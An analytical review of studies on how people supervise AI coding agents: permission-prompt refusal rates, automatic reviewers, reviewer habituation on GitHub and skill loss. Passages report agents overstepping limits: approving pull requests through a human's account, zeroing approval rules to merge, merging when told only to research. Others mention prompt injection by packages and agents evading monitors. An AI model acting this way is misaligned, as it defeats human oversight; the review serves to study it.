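*Counting the Bandages* (2026) develops a fuller model in which people choose both whether to check and for how long. The fewer errors they expect, the less time they should spend checking, and below a certain error rate they should stop. The model predicts that if people judge the error rate correctly and still find checking worthwhile, a better AI model saves them time but doesn't reduce the number of faults that get through, because they cut back their checking by just enough to cancel the improvement. Making the work easier to verify, for instance with better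 tests or diffs, should reduce both the time spent and the faults missed. The paper tests some of the model's other predictions, but on AI reviewers, so it remains unclear how closely people follow the model.

### Where that argument breaks down

The calculation is inconsistent because it assumes that checking misses half of all faults but treats every clean result as fault-free. If the missed faults are never discovered, 98 clean results imply an expected fault rate of about 2%, twice the earlier estimate. The developer who risks losing 120 minutes should then keep checking until they have seen 38 clean results instead of 18.

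Developers who have stopped checking learn even less about the agent's competence. If they approve a login counter that never resets, it may lock customers out weeks later, and they may never hear of the problem or connect it with their approval. Until they do, they count the approval as another success. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates this with users who can do a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. They learn the truth about the AI only when they verify. When they accept an answer unchecked, they get a noisier and overly optimistic signal, so the AI's perceived competence can rise while its actual competence stays the same.

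Checking therefore also shows whether the estimate of p is right, a benefit the inequality leaves out. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should confirm an agent's steps, similarly suggests that as agents make fewer errors, occasional checks matter less for catching errors and more for keeping the user's trust accurate. That is a reason to keep checking a few items even after the inequality no longer justifies it.

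The estimate is also reliable only if the next task resembles the earlier ones, and developers who come to trust an agent are likely to give it harder work. If an agent has corrected 98 spelling mistakes in the documentation, its record is little evidence that it can restructure the customer database. Restarting the estimate with no relevant results would give an expected fault rate of 50%. That is probably too pessimistic for a good agent, but there is no basis for applying the 1% figure to the database work either.

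This kind of error matters more when the possible loss is severe. An agent whose true fault rate is 3% will produce 98 clean results in a row about one time in 20. If a fault causes a loss of 6,000 minutes, checking that agent's work saves 90 minutes on average, three times the figure in the table. Deleting live customer data could cause a much larger loss. That loss may also fall on other people, while the developer alone spends time on checking, so skipping a check can save the developer time but leave everyone else worse off.

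*Counting the Bandages* finds that trusting an AI too much does more harm than trusting it too little, because excessive trust lets damaging faults through while excessive suspicion only wastes some minutes. If a person underestimates the error rate by a factor of m, the added loss is proportional to m − 1 − ln m. Someone who believes the rate is half its true value loses 0.31 units, and someone who believes it is double loses 0.19. When the estimate is off by a factor of four, the loss is 1.61 for an underestimate and 0.64 for an overestimate.

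Finally, d can fall if the developer lacks practice. After 8 clean results, with 120 minutes at stake, a 3-minute check saves 6 minutes if the developer finds half of all faults. If the developer finds only a fifth of them, the check saves 2.4 minutes, which is less time than it takes. Skipping it would be the right decision on those numbers, but only because the developer has become worse at checking. Each skipped check then removes another chance to practice.

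### Losing the skill to judge

Bainbridge saw this problem in plant operators. Physical skills decline without use, so an experienced operator may lose theirs after months of watching an automatic system. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also gain this knowledge mainly by using it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching can't fully replace that practice.

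Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no such picture, and is probably taking over because something unusual has gone wrong. They then need more skill than normal operation requires, even though they have had less practice.

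A developer asked at short notice to judge an agent's fix for a failing service is in much the same position. They may have written none of the surrounding code and have only a summary of the agent's recent changes. The problem could be worse for people who started their careers with agents. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

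Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, companies rely on human supervision while building agents whose use weakens the attention, judgment and expertise that supervision requires. They support this with several kinds of evidence:

- Research from the 1990s on the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who move from active control to passive monitoring lose track of the situation and struggle to step in.
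- An observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, which raised the possibility that they lose skill after working with AI.
- A study of brain activity that found weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.
- Interviews in which developers described growing distant from code they had to review, along with published complaints that supervising coding agents is tedious.

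Research on monitoring supports the claim that supervisors lose track of what a system is doing, but the evidence that they lose skill lastingly is weaker. The colonoscopy study is the closest parallel, but it was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. The essay writers were using AI to write, not supervising it, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how many faults a person would find. None of these studies followed developers over months of supervising agents to see whether they got worse at spotting bad code.

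The slogan also mostly concerns what happens when people stop doing a task themselves. Supervising an agent closely might preserve some skills, or even teach new ones, if the developer works through the code, so the slogan fits passive supervision better than supervision in general. With coding agents this distinction may not help much, because the person who delegates the programming is usually the one who has to check it. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts also rely too much on AI, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

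They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, often while following a plan with many steps. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to settle into good habits. This explains why adaptation may be harder, but it doesn't rule it out. They reply more convincingly to those who rely on better explanations. An explanation helps only if people read and question it, and passive reviewers have stopped doing that.

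Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. AI developers often use human approval to train or evaluate their systems. A tired supervisor may approve a plan because its explanation is fluent. If training counts that approval as a success, later versions of the agent may produce more confident summaries and plans that are easier to skim, which would encourage even less scrutiny. The agent would seem more competent without making fewer mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and do not demonstrate it in a deployed coding agent.

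One of their remedies is regular work without AI, so that people keep the expertise they need to judge its output. Bainbridge similarly suggested that plant operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or practice on a simulator. Bainbridge expected the most successful automated systems to need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to intervene. An afternoon of programming by hand takes up a developer's time now but may raise d for months, so someone who weighs each approval separately would never find a reason to do it.

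## How people respond to permission prompts

Claude Code users refuse about 3% of the permission prompts they see but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic, which published both figures in August 2026, suggests that many people click through prompts by reflex and review plans more carefully.

That may be true, but rejecting a plan also means something different from rejecting a command. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a developer rejects a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and telling the agent what to change. This is a normal part of drafting. A plan can also differ from what the developer wanted in many ways, whereas a command like `npm test` is nearly always fine. Developers could therefore reject far more plans than commands even if they paid equal attention to both.

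A 97% approval rate also does not by itself prove inattention. The automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex approves about 99% of the actions it checks, according to Trębacz and colleagues, yet it denied 90% of the overreaching actions in a test set that OpenAI built.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93%. The later rise to 97% could mean people were checking less, but the agent, the product and its users all changed over those months, and Anthropic may have calculated the two rates differently.

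People also respond to prompts by turning them off. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed, and Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff let Codex run any command beginning with `python` outside its sandbox, and one person had given standing permission for a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its safety checks off. The 97% figure excludes all requests for which people had already turned prompts off.

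### An experiment with planted commands

To find out what people do when they see a prompt they should refuse, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

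The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two objected, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

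The testers would have added very little to auto mode's protection. Combining their refusals with auto mode's blocks would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and only 5% of those it allowed.

The numbers from this experiment are hard to apply to ordinary work. The testers had no stake in the code, so they might reasonably have approved a command that would wipe a disposable environment. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. Their level of skill is unclear too, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text and developers in its chart.

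Anthropic didn't publish the commands, so "clearly dangerous" could cover anything from deleting a whole disk to sending a password file to an unfamiliar address. It also didn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell from the 13.6% how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused ordinary prompts about as rarely as Claude Code's users do, they noticed some of the danger, but not much.

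Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but these figures compare different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when each tester saw it. If it didn't, the late group may have contained more people who rushed through prompts, since they would have reached the 50th prompt sooner. The figures therefore don't show that any individual tester became less careful.

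Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made auto mode the default. A day later, the programmer Simon Willison agreed that people tire of confirming actions and that auto mode is a better solution than constant prompts. But he pointed out that auto mode had let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

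Even so, the low refusal rate is hard to explain away entirely. If developers working on their own code refused dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve about 59% of them.

### A game in which threats are common

People do much better when they are looking for danger. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. In over 40,000 runs, with 409,000 decisions, the average player missed a third of the threats. But players knew they were being tested, and about 34% of the commands were threats, whereas dangerous commands at work are rare and come without warning.

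The gap between these players and Anthropic's testers suggests that many people can recognize a dangerous command but don't expect one during routine work. The comparison is imperfect because the commands were different and people who choose to play a security game may know more about security.

Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk, but 35.0% of commands that went beyond the task, such as one that displays saved cloud passwords. They did worst on `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server. As with `./build.sh`, players couldn't tell what the script did from the command alone, but here the log just above the prompt showed it. They still approved the command 64.7% of the time.

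Looking for danger also made players refuse safe commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, a common way to clear out old build files, 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. A developer that suspicious at work would keep stopping the agent unnecessarily, and would probably soon relax or turn the prompts off.

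### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions in which people approved actions themselves with sessions in auto mode. It used May and June 2026 sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

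Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at the other severity levels Anthropic tested.

This comparison covers real work, unlike the experiment, but it is observational. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so its users had chosen it, and they may have had more experience or given the agent different kinds of work. If the agent tries to delete a database in auto mode, the classifier may block the attempt, and a session flagged for it would then count as harmless. That would be a real benefit of auto mode. But if the safety systems also flagged more trivial incidents in one mode than in the other, the percentages would differ even if both modes were equally safe. Anthropic gives neither the number of sessions nor the share of all sessions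 that its systems flagged, so readers can't tell from the figures how often serious harm occurs in ordinary use.

### What developers say they do

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about their own work and found that careful code reviewers were nearly as likely as others to approve actions without close review (61% against 67%). Overall, 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one of seven types of action this way. Developers seem to take some account of risk, since the share was highest for using the internet or connected services (36%) and lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files, though even there it was 21%.

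Respondents who knew of problems with agents weren't more careful about approving actions. Most respondents (73%) knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, such as generated code with passwords written into it. Of these, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

The odds of often approving without close review were about 2.8 times as high among people who knew of an incident, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 5.8. Wu and colleagues adjusted this estimate for how often and how long people had used agents, so the link doesn't seem to arise only because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. People who approve freely may be more likely to run into incidents themselves. Some may also rely on watching the agent and stepping in, as 57% of respondents said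 they did. The survey was taken at one point in time, so it can't show which of these explanations is correct.

Sixty-five respondents worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

Half of all respondents also agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they didn't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. Unlike people who approve by reflex, these developers knew they didn't fully understand the code and had decided that fixing that wasn't worth the time, so making them look at it again might not help. Yet 46% of respondents worried that others would hold them responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs.

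People who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to say they approved code they didn't understand. The correlation was only 0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and Wu and colleagues can't tell which came first. Supervision that is demanding could wear people down, or not understanding the code could make supervision more demanding.

These answers are self-reports, and "without close review" may mean a quick read to one developer and no read to another. The survey didn't ask about allow rules. A developer who has allowed every routine command sees only the unusual requests, so approving them carelessly is riskier than carelessly approving a stream of test runs. Wu and colleagues treat approval without close review as a habit rather than a mistake, since it can be reasonable for familiar, low-risk actions.

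The researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people finished too quickly to have answered carefully. The main results were in the same direction for respondents from social media and referrals as for those from a paid survey platform, which makes it less likely that one unreliable group produced them.

### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users may supervise differently rather than less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

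Anthropic attributes both increases to a change of strategy. Suppose two developers ask for the account lock. The new user approves each edit and command in advance, and so has little reason to interrupt. The experienced user lets the agent work, notices it starting to redesign the login page, and stops it. Both have kept the agent on course, but a researcher who looked only at approvals would conclude that the experienced user had stopped supervising.

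The survey by Wu and colleagues fits this account. Developers mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). These problems are easier to see by watching the agent work than by judging one command at a time.

However, interrupting is a poor substitute for approval when an action is quick and irreversible. A developer can stop a redesign and discard it, but a command that deletes a customer database may finish before anyone reacts. The typical turn lasts only about 45 seconds, so someone who looks away for a minute can miss all of it. In the same survey, only 34% of developers said they had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

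People often interrupt the agent for reasons other than correcting it. Anthropic had its Claude model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone. A rise in the interruption rate from 5% to 9% therefore doesn't mean that people caught nearly twice as many mistakes.

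The users at the two ends of the scale may also be different people. The study covered accounts opened after September 19, 2025 and appeared in mid-February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day or more. These users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Anthropic mentions two other possible causes. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and Claude Code's default settings at the time steered newcomers towards approving each action.

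At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If the agent needed less correction, its users were right to step in less often. But Claude also judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and it may have missed some of the faults that users missed.

### Automatic reviewers

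Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by handing most routine approvals to automatic reviewers. Auto mode is now the standard starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic. It works in stages:

1. The developer's own rules come first, but Claude Code sets aside very broad allow rules, such as one for any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous actions skip the review.
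2. Most actions that only read information, and most edits inside the project folder, go ahead without review.
3. The classifier judges nearly everything else. If it blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and can look for a safer way to continue.

The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Human reviewers lack this protection because a permission prompt usually includes the agent's own description of the proposed action.

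OpenAI's Auto-review covers fewer actions, reviewing only those that would take Codex outside its sandbox. Both systems still make mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, it might treat "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's history. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

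In March, Anthropic described auto mode as "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand, though it has since made the classifier stricter. The tester experiment suggests that such people are rare, but it doesn't show that they would gain anything by switching to auto mode.

Trębacz and colleagues likewise warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Testers misled it into approving commands, and an agent deliberately hiding its intentions might make a harmful request look harmless. Willison raises a similar worry about auto mode. Before the tests run, a malicious software package could tell the agent to fetch files with a tool that secretly sends the developer's data elsewhere. The instruction would look like ordinary setup to either a classifier or a person.

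### Decisions that still reach a person

Developers who use auto mode still have some decisions to make. Anthropic lists several:

- Plans, though the first option on offer is normally "Yes, and use auto mode".
- Actions covered by an ask rule.
- The first attempt to read files outside the project folder with the agent's file tools. The developer can allow all such reads from then on, and the prompt won't return.
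- Commands that Claude Code recognizes as deleting something critical, such as the user's home folder. In a terminal, the prompt has a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code refuses the command if nobody responds.
- Repeated blocks. After the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total, prompts come back until the developer approves one.

If the developer is away when the countdown ends, the deletion is refused by default, but a developer who clicks by reflex can still approve it.

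Prompts that appear after the classifier has just blocked several actions should get extra attention. But according to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. Developers may therefore learn that these prompts, like other prompts, are usually harmless, and start approving them just as quickly.

Auto mode also introduces a kind of approval that is harder to give without thinking. If the classifier blocks an action, the user can permit it in the conversation, but must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" isn't enough to let the agent overwrite a shared version of the code. The user must also say which branch, or line of development, it may overwrite. Unlike a single keypress, this requires an answer that depends on the request, but it doesn't guarantee comprehension, because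 someone could copy the branch name from the agent's last message without understanding it. Anthropic hasn't published evidence on whether people make better decisions this way.

A developer can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to deploy anything until they have reviewed it. The classifier then blocks deployment until the developer lifts the restriction. But if the session grows so long that Claude Code condenses the earlier conversation, the message and its limit can be lost, so a deny rule is safer for anything important.

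Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems, even though the company has just reported that people refuse only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The experiment didn't test this kind of review, so it gives little idea of how well people would do. A developer checking one database change they know to be risky is in a very different position from a tester answering the 50th prompt of a session.

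People still review finished code. By default, the classifier blocks the agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no person has approved. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, agents in auto mode work overnight and leave finished pull requests for people to review in the morning. Those reviewers had no part in most of the decisions that produced the code.

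## How reviewers of agents' pull requests change over time

GitHub records who reviewed a pull request, when, and what they decided, so researchers can follow the same people through months of reviewing agents' code. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, by contrast, tested each person only once.

The main study of how these reviewers change over time is *Habituation at the Gate*. It uses AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents submitted to GitHub projects, and covers only projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. It includes the 400 people who each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

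The researchers compared early and late reviews in two ways. They split each person's reviews at the midpoint, in date order, and compared the earlier half with the later half. They also pooled all the reviews, sorted them by the reviewer's experience at the time, and divided them into ten groups, or deciles.

| Measure | Early | Late | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved | 30.1% | 36.8% | Each person's earlier and later half |
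| Reviews that approved | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last decile |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last decile |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last decile |
| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Each person's earlier and later half |

Reviewers approved more often, requested changes less often, and left 22% fewer comments on particular lines of code. They also took longer to respond.

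In the later half of their reviews, 52% of reviewers approved at a higher rate than in the earlier half, 28% at a lower rate and 20% at the same rate. Half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, so for a typical reviewer one extra approval in either half of their reviews raises the rate for that half by about 12 points. Many of the individual changes must therefore be chance, and the figures are not good evidence that 52% of reviewers became more approving. But chance alone would produce about as many falls as rises, so the figures are good evidence that the group as a whole did.

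### Why the smaller rise is the safer figure

The rise is 14.5 points from the first decile to the last, but only 6.7 points from the first half to the second. Part of this difference arises because the rise is gradual, so averaging over each half makes it look smaller. The first and last deciles may also contain different people.

The paper describes sorting the pooled reviews by whether each was the reviewer's first, second and so on. If the deciles follow that order, only people with long histories can appear in the last ones. Half the reviewers did no more than 17 reviews, and everyone's first 17 reviews together fill at most six deciles. The last four deciles would then contain no reviews from that half and many from the 52 people who did 50 or more. If those 52 people approved more often from the start, the approval rate would rise from decile to decile even if nobody changed.

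Comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews avoids this problem because every reviewer appears in both halves. This comparison gives a rise of 6.7 points, or 6.1 if each reviewer counts equally. The 22% fall in comments comes from the deciles, so it may be too large for the same reason. The researchers also found a statistically significant fall in comments between the halves, but they don't report its size.

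### What the approval rate counts

The 30% approval rate is the share of reviews that approved a change, not the share of pull requests that were approved. A reviewer can submit several reviews on the same pull request, including ones that only comment, so the rate can make reviewers seem stricter than they were. Even in the last decile, about half of the reviews neither approved the change nor formally requested changes. Fifty-two of the 400 reviewers never approved anything.

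Suppose an agent submits a pull request for the account lock, and the reviewer comments twice before approving it, so one review in three is an approval. A month later, a similar pull request needs only one round of comments, so one review in two is an approval. The approval rate has risen from 33% to 50%, but the reviewer approved both pull requests and may have read them equally closely.

A drop in a reviewer's comments is also ambiguous, because the reviewer may just have fewer instructions to give an AI tool. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), another analysis of AIDev, found that 28% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check. The figure was under 2% on pull requests by human authors in a comparable set of projects.

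*Habituation at the Gate* puts most weight on the finding that the more a person's approval rate rose, the more their comments tended to fall (correlation −0.556). People whose rate rose by more than ten points left 0.48 fewer inline comments per review, while people whose rate barely moved commented about as much as before.

Some of this link is probably built into the measures, because a review that approves a change has less reason to contain comments than one that asks for more work. If a reviewer always leaves two comments when not approving and none when approving, a rise in their approval rate from 30% to 40% lowers their average from 1.4 comments per review to 1.2, however closely they read the code.

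### Justified trust, workload or habituation

The researchers offer three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that agents deserve more trust. A growing backlog may have delayed reviews and pushed reviewers towards approval. Or reviewers may have become habituated and begun approving by reflex. The researchers favor habituation under a growing workload, arguing that people with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly.

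That argument is weak because the number of comments depends on how many faults a reviewer finds and chooses to mention, as well as how hard they look. Someone who reads every line and comments on every fault will comment 22% less if the code has 22% fewer faults. Justified trust can also be a good reason to inspect less. The researchers had no measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the study. They acknowledge that if the agents improved, the rise in approvals would be rational.

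The longer wait for a review doesn't settle the question either. The wait is measured from when the pull request is opened, so most of it may be time in a queue.

Reviewers may also be approving more because they started out too suspicious and are correcting for it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones.

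*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes how one reviewer handled two pull requests from the agent Devin. Early in the project's use of Devin, the reviewer sent its work back several times, at one point telling it not to edit a file at all. Much later, the same reviewer merged another of its pull requests with hardly any discussion, after it had passed 13 of 15 automated checks. This could be because Devin had improved or because the reviewer was paying less attention.

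### How far the controls help

The researchers tried to rule out several other causes. If agents had improved for everyone at once, approval should have risen with the date rather than with each reviewer's experience. They fitted a separate statistical model for each of 343 reviewers, predicting approval from the date and the number of earlier reviews. Approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with the date for 46%. That favors experience as the explanation, but a reviewer's count of reviews always grows with the date, and 17 reviews are very few for separating the two effects.

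The pull requests stayed about the same size, so reviewers weren't approving more just because the changes were getting smaller. The changes could still have contained fewer mistakes.

The most informative comparison is with pull requests by human authors in the same projects. Approval of human work fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' work rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Reviewers evidently weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But this comparison has problems of its own:

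- January and July involve different agents. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, date the launch of both Codex and Copilot's coding agent to May 2025.
- Few of the pull requests date from January. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, found that 94% of those in their AIDev sample came from the second and third quarters of 2025, and for that reason they treat the data as a snapshot rather than a trend.
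- Some of the "human" pull requests probably weren't human. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 from AIDev's human sample because bots or AI agents had created them, which left 5,574. The two numbers add up to 6,618, exactly the size of the human sample in *Habituation at the Gate*.

Mislabeled pull requests would tend to make the two groups look more alike, so they don't explain why the groups diverged. But the researchers can't explain why approval of human work fell by almost nine points. If approval can change that much for unknown reasons, the seven-point rise for agents' work could also have a cause other than habituation.

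The mix of agents also matters. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) reports that projects in AIDev merged 82.6% of Codex's pull requests but only 43.0% of Copilot's. A reviewer who moved from Copilot's work to Codex's would probably approve more without becoming less careful. Decisions took a median of 13 hours for Copilot and under an hour for Codex, so a shift towards Copilot could explain part of the longer wait.

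A breakdown by agent partly deals with this. For Copilot, approvals rose by 9.1 points, with a plausible range of 5.8 to 12.3. For Devin, Codex and Cursor, the plausible ranges all include no change. The clearest evidence is therefore about Copilot, and most of it probably comes from the product's first few months, when reviewers were getting used to it and GitHub was presumably still improving it.

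### Studies that point the other way

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues followed Python projects from the AIDev dataset until November 2025 and divided each project's history with agents into four equal periods. An agent's pull request had an estimated 65.4% chance of being merged in the first period and 67.7% in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of comments also hardly changed. The study tracked projects rather than individual reviewers, so stricter new reviewers could have hidden a change among existing ones.

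The same study offers some evidence that trust in agents was justified. The share of agents' pull requests later found to have introduced a bug fell over time, most clearly between the second and third periods. But the researchers identified these bugs from later fixes, and people had had the least time to find and fix bugs in the newest pull requests. Popescu and colleagues found that agents' code changed more after merging than human code did, which is a reason to be cautious about how much trust agents had earned.

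Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, present their results as the opposite of habituation. They used a different GitHub dataset, covering 2,860 projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, over half of the agents' pull requests that projects merged had no human review. By February 2026, about 12% had none, slightly below the 14% for pull requests written by people. Projects also seemed to take risk into account, since they were much more likely to skip review for an agent's tests than for its bug fixes.

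Both findings could be true, because Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed the code, while *Habituation at the Gate* measured what regular reviewers decided. For example, a project that starts requiring a review for every change may get more reviews but less careful ones.

How often agents' pull requests get independent review also depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that in an average project, the author was the only human involved in 40.1% of agent pull requests. This was usually the developer who had run the agent. The share of agents' pull requests with independent review is 65.5% if that author counts as an independent reviewer and 25.4% if not, compared with 48.0% for human pull requests.

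Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61% of the agents' pull requests in AIDev, and visible human participation in only 16%. People who stopped reviewing and merged agents' work without comment would drop out of the data in *Habituation at the Gate*, although this would be the most extreme form of passive approval.

Maintainers may also judge work by the agent's reputation. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of coding agents' performance fixes, detected no association between a fix's acceptance and its content, description, tests or measurements. Acceptance was associated with how the project had treated the agent before. The paper does not establish whether that treatment changes as an agent builds a record.

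Together, these studies suggest that approval rose modestly among people who regularly reviewed agents' code in 2025. They don't establish supervision drift, because none tested whether the same reviewers let more faulty code through than before.

### When an agent approves through a person's account

All of this research depends on distinguishing human reviewers from software. Chung and Hassan point out that when automation performs a merge, the log records who carried it out but not who made the decision. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, describes a company where an approval could carry the name of a person who hadn't given it.

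Bashi AI, a London startup that builds software for analyzing loans, was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how a company protects its customers' data. Under the audit standard, companies should authorize, test and approve changes in a controlled way. The standard doesn't require review by a second person, but Bashi chose to use such reviews as evidence of its controls. No change could reach the main version of the code without a passing test and approval from an account other than the author's.

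Manji, the technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions at once. The agents had no GitHub accounts of their own and used Manji's, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the approval rules. From October 3 to 16, 2026, Bashi merged 263 pull requests into the main version, excluding routine bot updates. All 263 met the approval rule, but 71 of them (27%) met it only because of an approval that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change itself also carried marks of an agent's work.

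Over a slightly longer period starting on September 28, Manji's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and an agent submitted every approval. More than half came from a script that approved any change whose tests had all passed. In GitHub's records, these approvals looked the same as ones Manji had given by hand.

Manji had made some of these decisions personally and let agents make others, but kept no record of which. Some of the 71 merges may therefore have involved human judgment, and nobody can now find out how many. The approval record proves that a certain account approved a certain version at a certain time, but not that a person agreed, let alone understood the code.

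The agents could also change the rule. On September 29, a script run by an agent set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. Manji's instructions didn't reliably stop agents from merging pull requests. In August, an agent told only to research and report merged two.

On GitHub, the person who gives Copilot a task can't supply the required approval. That rule wouldn't have solved this problem, because it relies on GitHub being able to identify which work came from its agent and who requested it, and at Bashi the agents appeared as ordinary employees.

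Manji's evidence is unusually direct because saved transcripts show the commands the agents ran. But it comes from one three-person team, and Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper. The transcripts also cover only Manji's computer, so agents may have been involved in the other 192 merges, which were approved from engineers' accounts.

### What the two engineers said

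Manji asked the two engineers how they reviewed. On a scale from 1 to 5, one gave the statement that they read and understood every changed line a 3, and the other gave it a 4. The engineer who answered 3 normally read much, but not all, of the diff. This engineer had agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings and decided what to post. The engineer therefore still made a decision in these approvals, but was mainly checking what the agents had noticed and could miss problems they had overlooked.

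On October 14 one engineer approved eight linked pull requests in ten minutes, each with a written review of several hundred characters. If agents drafted the reviews, their length shows very little about what the engineer read, though anyone counting comments would have taken this for thorough work. AIDev may contain fewer such reviews because it dates from 2025, but researchers who repeat the study on newer data will have to consider them.

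An approval can also hide doubts. The engineer who used review agents approved two pull requests on condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both pull requests were merged without the fix. Formally requesting changes would have blocked the merges.

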